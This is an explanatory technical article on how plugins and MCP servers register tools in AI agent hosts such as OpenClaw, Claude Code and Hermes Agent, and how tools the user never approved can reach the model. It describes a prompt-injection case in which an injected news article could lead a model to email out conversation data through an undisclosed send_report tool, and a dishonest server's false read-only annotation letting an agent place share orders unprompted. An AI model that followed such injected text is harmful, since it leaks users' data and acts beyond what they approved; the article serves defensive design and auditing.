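# How plugins add tools to AI agents, and what undisclosed tools let an agent do

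## Tools, plugins and approval in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions and reading their results. The model produces only text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending a message. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and calls external tools. This software is also called the host.

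A tool is a named operation that the host runs when the model calls it. Hosts have some built-in tools, and plugins, which are separately packaged extensions, add more. But a plugin may add tools that its user doesn't know about, and the model can call those as easily as any others.

### One tool call from start to finish

The model learns about a tool from a short text called the tool definition. *Define tools*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, lists the main parts of a definition: a name, a plain-text description, and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs. One example in the guide is `get_stock_price`, which, according to its description, takes the ticker symbol of a company on a major US exchange and returns only the latest trade price in dollars. Its schema has a single required input, the ticker.

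Suppose a user types, "What is Apple trading at?" The host sends the model's provider a request containing the question and the tool's definition. The provider's interface writes the definition into the model's prompt, so the model reads it like any other text. The model could answer in words, but its training data doesn't include the current price, so it returns a structured call with the name `get_stock_price`, the input AAPL, and an identifier for the call.

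The call has no effect until the host runs it. The host finds the code for the named tool, runs it with the input from the call, and gets back a price, say 212.40 dollars. It then sends the model a second request containing the conversation so far, the call, and the result, labelled with the call's identifier. The model now has the price in its prompt and can write a reply to the user. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows the same exchange in code, using a weather tool. Longer tasks repeat this exchange many times. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose loop can end when the model replies without calling a tool. A limit on the number of rounds stops the loop if it goes on too long.

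By default, the model chooses which tool to use without the user naming it. According to Anthropic, the model calls a tool when the request fits the capability in the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation. The model also fills in the inputs, sometimes by guessing. If a user asks for the weather without naming a place, a Claude model may supply New York.

The result also comes back as text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. A stock price has little room for such text, but whoever writes a web page or an email can include sentences addressed to the model, which reads them in the same prompt as the user's request. Hosts label the parts of a conversation to help the model tell them apart, but the labels can be wrong. GitLab's advisory database records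 such a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent host that people can use through chat apps. OpenClaw stored messages sent from one session to another under the user's label and didn't record their source, so a model could mistake them for the user's own instructions. Even when an injection succeeds, the attacker can only make the model call tools that the host has offered, so a longer list of tools can let an attacker do more.

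### Where the code runs

A host runs on the user's computer or on a server, and its built-in tools run as part of it. A plugin's code runs wherever the host loads it. An in-process plugin runs inside the host's process, with all of the host's privileges. OpenClaw's "native" plugins work this way. OpenClaw does not sandbox them and places them within the same trust boundary as its core code. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* states that a malicious native plugin therefore amounts to arbitrary code execution inside the host. OpenClaw also accepts plugin bundles in other agents' formats, but it treats these as packs of metadata and content, mostly "skills", and imports no code from them.

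A host can also get tools from separate programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic. These programs, called MCP servers, run in their own processes, on the user's machine or someone else's. The host requests a list of the server's tools and passes their definitions to the model. When the model calls a tool, the host forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model. In OpenDev, Bui explains, connecting a server is enough to make its tools available to the agent on the next turn. Some tools run in neither the host nor a plugin. Anthropic's web search tool, for example, runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

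Little of this is visible to the model, which receives a list of tool definitions. It still matters in practice, because the code behind a definition may have full access to the user's machine or access only to a price feed.

### Three moments of approval

Installing a plugin is a decision about a package and its publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Plugins*, the user runs one command that names the package and then restarts the host. An optional allowlist limits which plugins may load, but an empty list restricts nothing. OpenClaw also ships with a browser plugin that is on by default, so the user may never have made a decision about it.

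Allowing a named tool is narrower than allowing a plugin. The user or an administrator accepts a specific tool, such as `get_stock_price`, and can read its description first. OpenClaw has separate allowlists for plugins and tools. If the plugin list has any entries, a tool from an unlisted plugin stays blocked even if the tool list names it. A single tool can still perform several operations. Anthropic advises developers to combine related operations, such as creating, reviewing and merging a code change, into one tool with an input that selects among them. A user who allows that tool by name allows all three operations.

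The last stage of approval is confirming a single call, when its inputs are known. Only then could the user notice that the agent is about to look up New York when the question was about Leeds. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend pausing for confirmation before high-stakes actions, such as a payment or a critical email. Model Context Protocol (2026), the current MCP specification, goes further and says there should always be a human who can deny a tool call. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), lists confirmation prompts among the things an application should present. In these specifications, however, "should" marks a recommendation, and the design of the interface is left to each host.

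In the current version of the protocol, a tool's server can also request the user's consent. It responds to a call with the request and finishes the work only after the host resends the call with the user's answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before a tool creates a project that costs money or runs a query that would delete data. This is useful when the server is honest, but it doesn't protect users from a dishonest server, because the server's author decides when to request consent.

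Hosts also let users answer approval requests in advance. OpenDev has three levels of approval (manual, semi-automatic and automatic) and can store lasting permissions, with rules that match patterns or the opening words of a command. A user who stores a permission when confirming one call also consents to later calls that match the rule, and may never look at them.

### Registered, effective and approved tools

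Registration adds a tool to the host's list of available tools. The registered set is every tool that built-in code, plugins and connected servers have put on that list. Hosts then filter it by settings, credentials or the job at hand, leaving the effective set, which is the tools the model can call in a given run. The approved set is the tools the user knew about and agreed to. A program can in principle print out the registered and effective sets, but the host has a record of the approved set only where it asked the user.

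OpenClaw has close counterparts to the two software sets. One command lists the catalogue of tools and marks each as core or plugin, and another previews the effective tools for a session. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol operator methods* cautions that the preview is "not the exact tool inventory of an active run", because credentials, discovery and the final policy for the run can still change what the host offers. A user who checks the preview may therefore expect a tool or two more or fewer than the agent has during the run.

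The effective set of tools can also differ between parts of the same agent. When OpenDev plans a change to a program, it hands the planning to a second agent whose tool definitions cover only tools for reading. Bui chose this over a run-time check. The planner cannot attempt to write because it never receives the writing tools.

An undisclosed tool is a tool in the effective set that is outside the approved set because nobody told the user about it. If a user reads about a tool and refuses it, but a faulty filter lets it through anyway, the tool is not undisclosed. The host has failed to enforce the refusal, and better disclosure would not fix that.

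An invented example shows how the sets can differ. A user finds a stock-quote plugin whose page describes one tool, `get_stock_price`, and approves that tool. But the plugin registers four tools. For simplicity, this host has no others.

| Tool | What it does | Registered | Effective | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_stock_price` | Looks up the latest price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `get_company_news` | Fetches recent articles about a company | Yes | Yes | No |
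| `send_report` | Emails a summary to a given address | Yes | Yes | No |
| `place_order` | Buys or sells shares | Yes | No, as it needs a brokerage login | No |

The user approved one tool, but the host offers the model three, two of them undisclosed. The model cannot call `place_order` in this run. But if the user connects a brokerage account next month for another purpose, and the host's filter then lets `place_order` through, it will become a third undisclosed tool without any new installation.

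When the user asks what Apple is trading at and why the price moved, the model calls `get_stock_price` and then `get_company_news`, because both descriptions fit the question. It can't tell which of them the user approved, since a tool's name, description and input schema have no field for consent. The extra call probably improves the answer and may well please the user, but it also brings articles by strangers into the conversation while `send_report` is available. An article containing a prompt injection could lead the model to email out whatever else is in the conversation. With `get_stock_price` alone, the agent would have had no outside prose to read and no way to send anything.

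None of this requires bad intent. The plugin's author may have written `send_report` to steal data, built it for testing and forgotten to remove it, or considered it a good feature and neglected to update the plugin's page. The tool is undisclosed in every case, and the injected article is as dangerous with a forgotten email tool as with a malicious one.

Hosts could close part of this gap by following another recommendation in the Model Context Protocol specification, which is to make clear to users which tools they expose to the model. The user in the example would then see the names of all three tools, including the two that the plugin's page didn't describe, but seeing a tool's name doesn't mean the user has agreed to its use.

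### Where approval belongs

One view is that approval belongs at installation, because code that runs inside the host can do whatever the host can. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) describes OpenClaw's policy as treating plugins as trusted code for this reason. A second view is that each named tool needs approval, so that the model can call only tools the user has seen and accepted, and any tool added later needs a new decision. A third view is that approval should apply to the effects of each call, with the host limiting or checking what the call may read, change or send, regardless of the tool.

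## How a plugin registers a tool

Hosts differ in how much a plugin must declare before its code runs. OpenClaw requires a written declaration and documents each step, so it is the main example here. MCP servers declare their tools only when a host requests the list.

### The manifest

Every OpenClaw plugin ships with a manifest, a small file called `openclaw.plugin.json` that the host reads before it loads any of the plugin's code. OpenClaw's *Tool plugins*, a guide for plugin authors, builds one for a plugin that fetches stock quotes. Without its name, version and settings, the file looks like this:

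```json
{
  "id": "stock-quotes",
  "activation": { "onStartup": true },
  "contracts": { "tools": ["stock_quote"] }
}
```

The `contracts.tools` entry lists the agent tools the plugin owns. When a run needs a tool, the host can check each plugin's list and load only the plugin that owns it. The `activation` entry controls when the plugin loads. This plugin loads when the Gateway, OpenClaw's long-running main process, starts. If `onStartup` were false, it would stay unloaded until something needed it.

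The design seems mainly intended for speed, but it also lets a cautious user read a list of tool names before any code runs. The list contains little else, because the tools' descriptions and input schemas are in the code. According to OpenClaw's *Manifest capability fields*, an author can also mark a tool as `sideEffecting`, meaning that it may change something lasting or external. The mark is optional, and the user has to trust the author to apply it accurately.

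### The registration call

When OpenClaw loads a plugin, it calls the plugin's `register` function with an object named `api`. To add a tool, the plugin calls `api.registerTool` with a name, a description, an input schema and the function that implements the tool. OpenClaw's *Building plugins* explains that the host skips a registration that lacks a name, schema or function, and reports it in the plugin's diagnostics.

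A plugin that only adds tools with fixed names can use a helper, `defineToolPlugin`, which takes a static list of tools. A build command copies the names from that list into the manifest. Rerunning the command after each change keeps the manifest consistent with the code.

A registration can also include advice on when and how to use the tool, in a `promptGuidance` option separate from the tool's definition. OpenClaw adds this advice to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, in every run where the model can call the tool. A user who reads only the tool's description may therefore miss some of what the plugin's author wrote for the model.

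The host can describe a plugin's tools to the model without loading the plugin each time. Since version 2026.5.2, OpenClaw (2026) has cached the descriptors that plugins pass to `api.registerTool`. It uses the cached copy to plan prompts and loads the live tool to run a call. The host uses the manifest and the cached descriptor to find and describe a tool, but the live code determines what the tool does.

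### When the manifest omits a name

Suppose a developer adds a tool called `send_report` to the stock-quote plugin's code but forgets to list it in the manifest. OpenClaw's *Building plugins* requires the manifest to declare every tool that the code registers, and its *Manifest capability fields* says that registrations "must match" the list. Neither guide says what the host does at run time with an undeclared tool. *Tool plugins* mentions only two symptoms of an outdated manifest: a tool can go missing from discovery, or the host can attribute a registration error to the wrong plugin.

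If a plugin loads only on demand and no manifest lists `send_report`, the host has no reason to load the plugin for that tool, so the tool could be missing. The stock-quote plugin loads at startup, however, so its code runs and tries to register `send_report` anyway. The guides don't specify whether OpenClaw then accepts or refuses the tool.

OpenClaw's documentation is clearer about what happens to some other undeclared registrations. A plugin can supply a policy that checks tool calls before they run, and OpenClaw rejects such a policy from an installed plugin if the manifest doesn't declare it. OpenClaw also ignores undeclared hooks for outside login services. Rejecting undeclared tools would fit this pattern, but a user can't infer from the word "must" that OpenClaw does so.

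OpenClaw's `plugins validate` command can catch this mistake by comparing the tool names in the manifest with those in the code, but only for plugins built with `defineToolPlugin`. For "fully dynamic tool registration", where the code determines the tool names as it runs, OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK tools and commands* directs plugin authors to call `api.registerTool` themselves. The manifest for such a plugin would have to list every name the code might produce, and the validator has no static list in the code to compare it with.

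A user can make a similar comparison after installation. The `plugins inspect` command normally reports what the manifest declares. With the `--runtime` flag, according to OpenClaw, it loads the plugin and also lists the tools that the code registered. If the host accepted `send_report`, the tool should appear only in the `--runtime` report. The plugin's code has already run by the time the user sees that report.

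### Optional tools and factories

OpenClaw treats a tool as required, and makes it available whenever the plugin is enabled, unless the plugin's author marks it as optional. A user who enables the plugin therefore enables all of its required tools, including any they haven't heard of. OpenClaw leaves an optional tool off the model's list until the user allows it. It recommends this setting for tools with side effects, which would include `send_report`, but the plugin's author decides whether to use it.

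A user can also opt in to all of a plugin's tools at once by entering the plugin's identifier in the `tools.allow` setting instead of a tool's name. This presumably includes tools that a later version adds. A plugin's author can also attach a tool to one of OpenClaw's built-in profiles, such as "coding" or "messaging", and the host then exposes the tool by default to agents with that profile. The user's allow and deny rules override the author's choice.

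Some tools make sense only in certain runs. For these, the plugin registers a factory, a function that OpenClaw calls with details of the current run. The factory can return a tool, several tools, or nothing. *Tool plugins* describes a workflow tool whose factory returns nothing when the session is sandboxed, so the model never receives the tool. A factory for `place_order` could check for a brokerage login in the same way. The manifest can also name the credentials or settings that a tool needs, so that OpenClaw doesn't load a plugin only to get nothing back.

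Factories make a plugin harder to inspect. `plugins inspect --runtime` never calls them, so it can't show the tools they would build. The factory also supplies the tool's schema each time the host assembles its tool list, so a tool could keep the same name but accept different inputs from one run to the next.

### Tools from an MCP server

MCP's tool interface has no counterpart to `contracts.tools`. The host gets the tool definitions by sending a `tools/list` request and forwards the model's calls in separate `tools/call` requests. The list can also contain annotations, the server's own statements about how its tools behave. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, part of the current specification, allows the list to change, so a server can add tools long after the user connected it.

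The revision of 28 July 2026 changed what a host can expect from these lists. Under the previous revision, a connection began with a handshake, and a server could give it a session identifier. Two connections to the same server could receive different lists. The new revision removes the handshake and sessions, and each request now carries the protocol version and client capabilities. At the release, the Model Context Protocol maintainers said their main reason was scale, since any copy of a server can now answer any request.

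The change also helps anyone who reviews tools before approving them. Previously, a server could offer three tools on a reviewer's connection and four on a user's without breaking the protocol. Now the list must not depend on the connection or change as a side effect of other requests. It may still depend on the credentials sent with the request, so a server can reserve `place_order` for people with brokerage accounts. To see the same list as a user, a reviewer needs the same permissions and has to check at about the same time. A dishonest server operator can still break the rule, and a host that receives only its own list would not detect the violation.

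The revision also requires two caching fields in every reply to `tools/list`. `ttlMs` is a hint for how many milliseconds the host may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` controls whether shared systems between the host and the server may store it. The specification's example sets `ttlMs` to 300,000, or five minutes.

Change notices are now opt-in. According to Model Context Protocol, a host opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and selects the types of notice it wants, such as changes to the tool list. A server that supports tool-list notices should then send one when its tools change. The notice doesn't contain the new definitions, so the host has to send `tools/list` again.

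### When a new tool reaches the host

Suppose a host fetches a server's tool list at 10:00 and can cache it for five minutes, and the server adds `send_report` at 10:01. A host with an open stream can receive a notice and fetch the new list within moments. A host that relies on its cache may not find the tool until 10:05, or later if it has no reason to check. Either way, the model can use `send_report` only after the host includes it in a request to the model. The server sends the notice to the host, so the user learns of the new tool only if the host displays it.

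In OpenClaw, a plugin's tools become available when the host loads the plugin. *Tool plugins* says that a new installation takes effect automatically in a running local Gateway, although OpenClaw's general instructions include a restart. After an update, OpenClaw keeps work in progress on the old version and uses the new version for later work once it has loaded. A task already running should therefore keep the tools it started with.

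Tools from other devices are less consistently available. An OpenClaw plugin can run commands on a connected computer or phone, which OpenClaw calls a node, and offer them to the model as tools. The Gateway includes such a tool only if the command is approved for that device and only while the device is connected, so closing a laptop can change which tools the model has.

### Listing a tool does not authorise a call

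The model may try to call any tool on the list, but not every call should go ahead. The list and the call are separate requests, so the user's permission may have ended in between, or a client may send a tool name that it never received in a list. MCP therefore requires servers to enforce their own access controls.

Companies can add another check by placing a gateway between the host and the server. Since the July revision, requests sent over HTTP carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, which the gateway can read without reading the message body. A company could let every `tools/list` request through but block `tools/call` for `place_order`, so the agent would see the tool but be unable to use it.

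OpenClaw separates the decision to show the model a tool from the decision to approve a particular action, and both happen inside the host. Marking a tool as optional affects whether the model sees it. A plugin requests permission for a particular action after the model selects the tool and before the action runs.

Even a check made when the host builds the tool list can be out of date by the time a tool acts. A factory can withhold a tool from everyone except the agent's owner, but the run's authority may end while the tool waits for a file or a web service. OpenClaw tells developers to make such tools check the authority again immediately before writing or sending anything. This helps careful developers but does little against malicious ones, because the plugin's own code has to make the check.

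### Other ways to register tools

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a plugin bring its own MCP servers, which start when the user enables the plugin. Anthropic says a plugin can declare its servers in a `.mcp.json` file or in the `mcpServers` field of its manifest, which is optional. If both use the same server name, the later declaration replaces the earlier one. Someone who reads only the manifest could miss a server. Reading both gives the servers' names but not their tools, which the host gets by requesting each server's tool list. The manifest can also point to a server bundle at a web address, in which case the plugin's package doesn't contain the server's code.

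Hermes Agent, a host from Nous Research, registers tools as a side effect of loading code. Each built-in tool file calls a function named `registry.register` as soon as the host imports the file. According to Nous Research's *Tools Runtime*, the host scans the source code in one folder for such calls and imports every file that contains one. A developer can therefore add a built-in tool by putting its file in the folder, without updating a list. The registration can contain two descriptions of the tool, one in the schema and one for the host's own records. The model receives the one in the schema, so a person who reads the other may get a different account of the tool.

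WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a page offer tools to an agent working in the browser. A script on the page registers each tool with a name, a description, an input schema and a function to run. The user installs nothing, so opening a website can add tools to an agent in the middle of a task. The tools go away when the page closes.

| Route | Who registers tools | When | Static list of tool names | Can the list change during a run? |
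|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw plugin | The plugin's code | When the host loads the plugin | Yes, in `contracts.tools` | Plugin updates apply to later work, but a device's tools depend on its connection |
| MCP server | The server, in its reply to `tools/list` | Each time the host requests the list | None in the tool interface | Yes, once the host fetches a new list |
| Claude Code plugin | The MCP servers that the plugin brings | After the servers start | No, the plugin declares only servers | Yes, as with other MCP servers |
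| Hermes Agent | Built-in files, MCP servers and plugins | When the host imports the code or connects to a server | None for built-in tools | Availability checks can change it when the host rebuilds the list |
| WebMCP | A script on a web page | While the page is open | None required | Yes |

### From registration to the model

Before it calls the model, the host has to combine all these registrations into one list. Hermes Agent collects its built-in tools first, then those from MCP servers, then those from plugins. OpenClaw's published type definitions describe one tool plan shared by the core, plugins, chat channels and MCP servers.

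Tools collected from different sources may have the same name. Hermes normally rejects a new tool if a tool from another group already has its name, and OpenClaw skips a plugin's tool if a core tool has the same name. MCP expects names to be unique only within one server. Its specification recommends that hosts combining several servers distinguish their tools, for example by adding a server identifier to each name.

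The host then filters the collection. Hermes groups its tools into named toolsets. If the settings list toolsets to enable, Hermes includes only those. If they list toolsets to disable, it includes all the others. With neither list, it includes every toolset, so a user who never opens the settings gets them all.

Hermes then runs an availability check for each tool that has one. The check might test for an API key, a running service or an installed program, and Hermes leaves the tool out if the check fails or crashes. `place_order` could therefore appear in a host's list without a new installation if the user adds a brokerage key for some other purpose and the next check succeeds.

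A policy filter protects the user only if it runs after all tools have been added. GitLab's *Bundled MCP/LSP tools could bypass configured tool policy* (2026), recorded in its advisory database in April, describes a flaw in which OpenClaw added some bundled tools after its policy filter had run, so a tool that the policy prohibited could still reach the model.

Some definitions change after filtering, so the one the model reads can differ slightly from the one in the plugin's source code. Hermes rewrites the schemas of a few tools so that they mention only tools that passed the filter, because a model that reads about a missing tool may try to call it. OpenClaw adapts schemas to the model's provider. It removes some restrictions on inputs for Google's Gemini models, and for every provider it replaces the parts of a schema nested more than 128 levels deep with a schema that accepts anything.

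Finally, the host sends the definitions to the model along with the conversation. With many plugins, the definitions can take up much of the prompt, so Hermes has an optional feature, described in Nous Research's *Tool Search*, that replaces those of plugin and MCP tools with three "bridge" tools. The model uses these to load a tool's definition when it needs one. The prompt still includes the full definitions of most built-in tools. With this feature on, `send_report` can be available to the model even if its definition isn't in the prompt at the start of a run.

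## How to tell a built-in tool from a plugin's tool

A host combines the tools from its core, its plugins and its MCP servers into one list before it calls the model. The host usually keeps a record of where each tool came from. The user sees only the parts of that record that the interface displays, and the model receives almost none of it.

### What the host, the user and the model see

OpenClaw's type definitions give every tool an owner, which can be the core, a plugin, a channel (a connection to a chat app) or an MCP server. Every owner except the core has an identifier. A separate field records which component runs the tool's code.

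Hoffman's *Gateway/UI*, a change to OpenClaw's control panel, made part of this record visible to users by labelling each tool either `core` or `plugin:` followed by the plugin's identifier. If the panel can't get the catalogue from the running host, it shows a fixed list instead, which presumably leaves out anything the user has installed. The panel's headings don't reliably show where a tool comes from. According to OpenClaw, a plugin's tool can stay in a built-in section such as Memory, and only the identifier shows which plugin provides it.

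The model receives a name, a description and an input schema, with no field for origin. If a user asks the agent whether `send_report` is a built-in tool, the model has little to go on except wording that the tool's author chose. The signs that people and hosts can use vary in reliability:

| Sign of origin | Who supplies it | Can a plugin or server fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, title and description | The tool's author | Yes |
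| Prefix on the tool name | The host, from names that authors or users chose | In part, by choosing a misleading plugin name |
| Owner in the host's records | The host | Not by ordinary registration, though in-process code could tamper with the records |
| Plugin identifier | The plugin's author | Yes, unless the host reserves identifiers |
| Tool annotations | The server's author | Yes |

### Name prefixes

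Claude Code gives an MCP tool a name of the form `mcp__server__tool`. If the server came with a plugin, the `server` part begins with `plugin_` and the plugin's name, as in `mcp__plugin_stock-quotes_prices__get_stock_price`. Other plugin components get a shorter prefix. In Anthropic's example, the agent `reviewer` in the plugin `deploy-tools` appears as `deploy-tools:reviewer`.

The host adds the prefix, so a plugin can't simply leave it off. The prefix is therefore good evidence that a component came from a plugin, but weaker evidence of who made the plugin, because the author chose the name. The user may also know the plugin by a different name. Claude Code's interface shows a plugin's display name, if it has one, instead of its own name, and a marketplace can override that display name. A marketplace can also list the plugin under another name. The user's settings then record the name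 from the marketplace listing, while the components keep the name from the manifest. Someone who enabled "market-data" might not recognise components labelled `stock-quotes`.

OpenClaw adds a prefix to the names of tools from MCP servers but not to those from native plugins. The tool in its stock-quote example is called `stock_quote`, which looks no different from a core tool such as `web_search`. So a tool without a prefix isn't necessarily built in. A native plugin could presumably also name a tool `outlook__archive`, which would make it look as if it came from an Outlook server.

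The prefix may not match what the user typed. In *Configuration*, OpenClaw's reference for tool policy, a server listed as "Outlook Graph" gets the prefix `outlook-graph__`. The host replaces unusual characters with hyphens, adds `mcp-` if the name doesn't start with a letter, and may shorten a long prefix or add a suffix to a duplicate. For servers in the user's own settings, the prefix is still based on a name in those settings. Each MCP server also reports its own name, but Model Context Protocol advises hosts not to use it to tell servers apart, since two servers can report the same one.

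### When two tools have the same name

If a plugin's `message` tool replaced OpenClaw's core `message` tool, every later call to `message` would run the plugin's code under a name the user already trusted. OpenClaw prevents this by skipping the plugin's `message` tool, but the plugin's other tools can still load.

A plugin's identifier can cause a similar problem, because OpenClaw's allowlist accepts both tool names and plugin identifiers. If a plugin had the identifier `message`, a user who allowed the `message` tool might unintentionally allow everything in the plugin. To prevent this, OpenClaw's code has blocked any plugin whose identifier matches the name of a core tool.

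Some software treats a duplicate tool name as an error. TanStack's *DuplicateToolNameError* describes how a library for building AI applications does this. The error usually occurs when a developer adds a model provider's own web search tool alongside an ordinary function called `web_search`. Providers reject such a pair, so the library raises an error before it builds the request. The developer therefore learns about the conflict, whereas a user whose host silently skips a tool may not.

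None of these rules catches a tool whose name is only similar to a built-in tool's. A plugin can offer `send_message` alongside the core's `message`, and the model will choose between them largely by their descriptions. Approval prompts can also be ambiguous if different parts of a request identify the tool differently. OpenClaw changed one of its approval paths to use a single canonical identity for each tool and to withhold approval when the identifiers in a request conflict.

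### How far to trust the host's record

OpenClaw's record of which plugin owns a tool is stronger evidence than the tool's name. OpenClaw attaches the plugin's identifier to each plugin tool and looks up the tool's metadata by identifier and name together, so two plugins that each have a `search` tool have separate entries. Writing "built-in" in a tool's description doesn't change the owner in this record.

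An in-process plugin runs with the host's privileges, so malicious code could in principle alter the host's records or what the control panel displays. These records are reliable for plugins that aren't malicious, even carelessly written ones, but they can't prove a tool's origin once malicious code is running in the same process.

The other weakness is that the plugin allowlist approves plugins by identifier, not by the source of their code. OpenClaw's *Plugins (Extensions)*, from spring 2026, warns about this. Someone could deliberately give a workspace plugin, which sits in the folder where the agent is working, the same identifier as a plugin shipped with OpenClaw. Once the user enabled or allowlisted the workspace plugin, it replaced the shipped copy. OpenClaw described this as useful for testing and urgent fixes, but a folder can also come from a stranger, for instance as a downloaded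 code project.

Three flaws reported in 2026 show what happened when the safeguards around this arrangement failed:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-41396* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a settings file in the workspace that could change which directory OpenClaw treated as the home of its bundled plugins. An attacker who controlled the file could have malicious plugins treated as OpenClaw's own. The flaw affected versions before 2026.3.31.
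- Before version 2026.4.9, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43569* (2026), an automated setup could enable an untrusted workspace plugin without the user's explicit consent if the plugin shadowed a login option for a model provider.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-43571 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, covers versions before 2026.4.10. When setting up a chat channel, OpenClaw could find a workspace plugin before the bundled one that it imitated.

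In each case, the problem was how the host decided which code deserved a trusted status or name. A correct-looking identifier in the tool list would not have revealed it. A user has to check where the plugin's files came from. `openclaw plugins inspect` shows the source and installation details. The command omits those details if a package's ownership is ambiguous, according to OpenClaw's *Inspect and diagnose plugins*, so missing details deserve attention.

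### Names that pass as the vendor's own

A plugin can also use its name to look like a vendor's product, without copying an existing plugin. Anthropic's `claude plugin validate` command checks whether a plugin's name "passes as one of Anthropic's own". The check ignores capitalization and treats consecutive separators as one, so an extra hyphen won't get around it. Depending on the name, the command reports an error or a warning, and the commands that create and tag a plugin reject any name that produces the error.

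Anthropic notes that Claude Code will still install and load a plugin with a refused name. The check helps honest authors avoid confusing names and warns anyone who runs the validator, but it doesn't stop someone from writing the manifest by hand and distributing the plugin. Users therefore can't assume that a plugin with "Anthropic" in its name passed a check just because it loaded.

OpenClaw gives its official plugins some protection at installation. According to the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's command reference, a user who installs `diffs` gets the official plugin of that name, even if the npm package registry has another package called `diffs`. To install the other package, the user has to give a more specific name. This protects users who type the short name, but not those who paste a full package name from a web page.

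### Tool annotations

MCP servers attach annotations to their tools, but these annotations don't identify who made a tool. A host needs to establish a tool's origin before it can determine whether to trust its annotations.

The protocol has four yes-or-no hints about behaviour, which Model Context Protocol reviewed in a post of March 2026:

| Hint | What it says about the tool | Value if the server omits it |
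|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | It doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may change or destroy things and bring in outside content. A trusted server can use annotations to spare the user some confirmation prompts, for example by marking a price lookup as read-only.

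A dishonest server can do the same with `place_order`. If the host treats the tool as read-only, it may let the agent buy shares without the confirmation prompt that might have exposed the false annotation. For this reason, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Falsely marking a price lookup as destructive does much less harm, since it only causes unnecessary prompts. A cautious host could therefore use an untrusted server's annotations only when they warn of risk.

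The developers of MCP disagreed about this when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be useful if it could be trusted, but asked what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to believe. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. They compromised in the March 2025 revision of the specification, which introduced annotations. Every annotation is a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server.

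By March 2026, there were five open proposals for new annotations or similar features, including hints for secrets and unsafe output. GitHub and OpenAI had co-written one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps when they used MCP in production. One argument for more annotations was that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. The maintainers cited programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A tool that searches email supplies only some of these, but another server's tool may supply the rest. With richer annotations, a host could detect the combination and require approval before any data is sent out.

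The maintainers were cautious about adding more annotations. They proposed asking what a client would do differently because of each new one, a question Jonathan Hefner had raised about an early draft of one of the proposals. They also distinguished hints from contracts, arguing that a feature that is useful only when an annotation is true belongs in the authorisation system or the runtime, where software can enforce it. A host that must be certain that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

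Model Context Protocol's account of actual use supports some of that caution. Many servers provided no annotations, and clients differed in how strictly they applied the defaults. Most clients treated installation as the sign of trust. No MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. Developers of autonomous agents tended to see confirmations as friction and relied on sandboxes, while companies wanted more annotations. A new hint would have little effect on tool approval until more hosts used the existing ones.

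### Cases that don't fit the distinction

Plugins that ship with the host are written by the vendor but are still plugins, so "built-in" and "first-party" are not interchangeable. OpenClaw's *Overview* of its capabilities lists Screen and Tool Search under both built-in tools and plugin-provided tools. It lists `browser` as built in, although OpenClaw ships a browser plugin. Bundled plugins belong with the core if the user wants to know who wrote the code, but with the other plugins if the user wants to know what can be switched off separately.

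OpenClaw's policy groups don't cleanly separate built-in tools from plugin tools either. `group:plugins` covers the tools of all loaded plugins, including configured MCP servers, so denying it could remove some of OpenClaw's own tools as well as third-party ones. `group:openclaw` excludes plugin tools but also omits several core ones, including `read`, `write` and `exec`. For policy purposes, OpenClaw assigns the tools of configured MCP servers to a plugin called `bundle-mcp`, but its session preview lists their source as `mcp`. Both labels are correct within their own system, but a script that counts plugin tools will get a different total depending on which label it uses.

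A proxy can hide which server a tool came from. If one MCP server combines the tools of five others, the host records the server it connected to and may have no record of the other five. The proxy can put the original server's name in each tool's name, but the host then has to rely on the proxy to label the tools correctly. A tool can also keep the same name while its code runs somewhere else. clawtool, a program that links several coding agents on one machine, can send Bash, Read, Edit and Write calls to a separate container instead of running them in the host's process.

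Search catalogues remove many tools from the model's initial list. In OpenClaw's optional Code Mode, that list normally contains only `exec` and `wait`, and the model calls most other tools by writing code. OpenClaw's ordinary tool for running commands is also named `exec`, so a log that records only the name may not show which tool ran. A hidden tool doesn't necessarily come from a plugin. Nous Research's default list of tools to defer in Hermes Agent includes several built-in tools, such as image generation, text-to-speech and session search.

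Some frameworks have no built-in tools. In TanStack's library, the developer passes the tools for a chat to one function in a single list, which can mix the developer's own tools with tools from other people's packages. If the application's users need to know where each tool came from, the developer has to record and display that.

### An audit with three lists

Since no single sign is conclusive, it helps to compare what the manifest declares, what the code registers and what the model receives. Suppose the stock-quote plugin from OpenClaw's guide has grown to include several more tools. Two commands, both on the current list in OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI*, produce the first two lists:

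```bash
openclaw plugins inspect stock-quotes --json
openclaw plugins inspect stock-quotes --runtime --json
```

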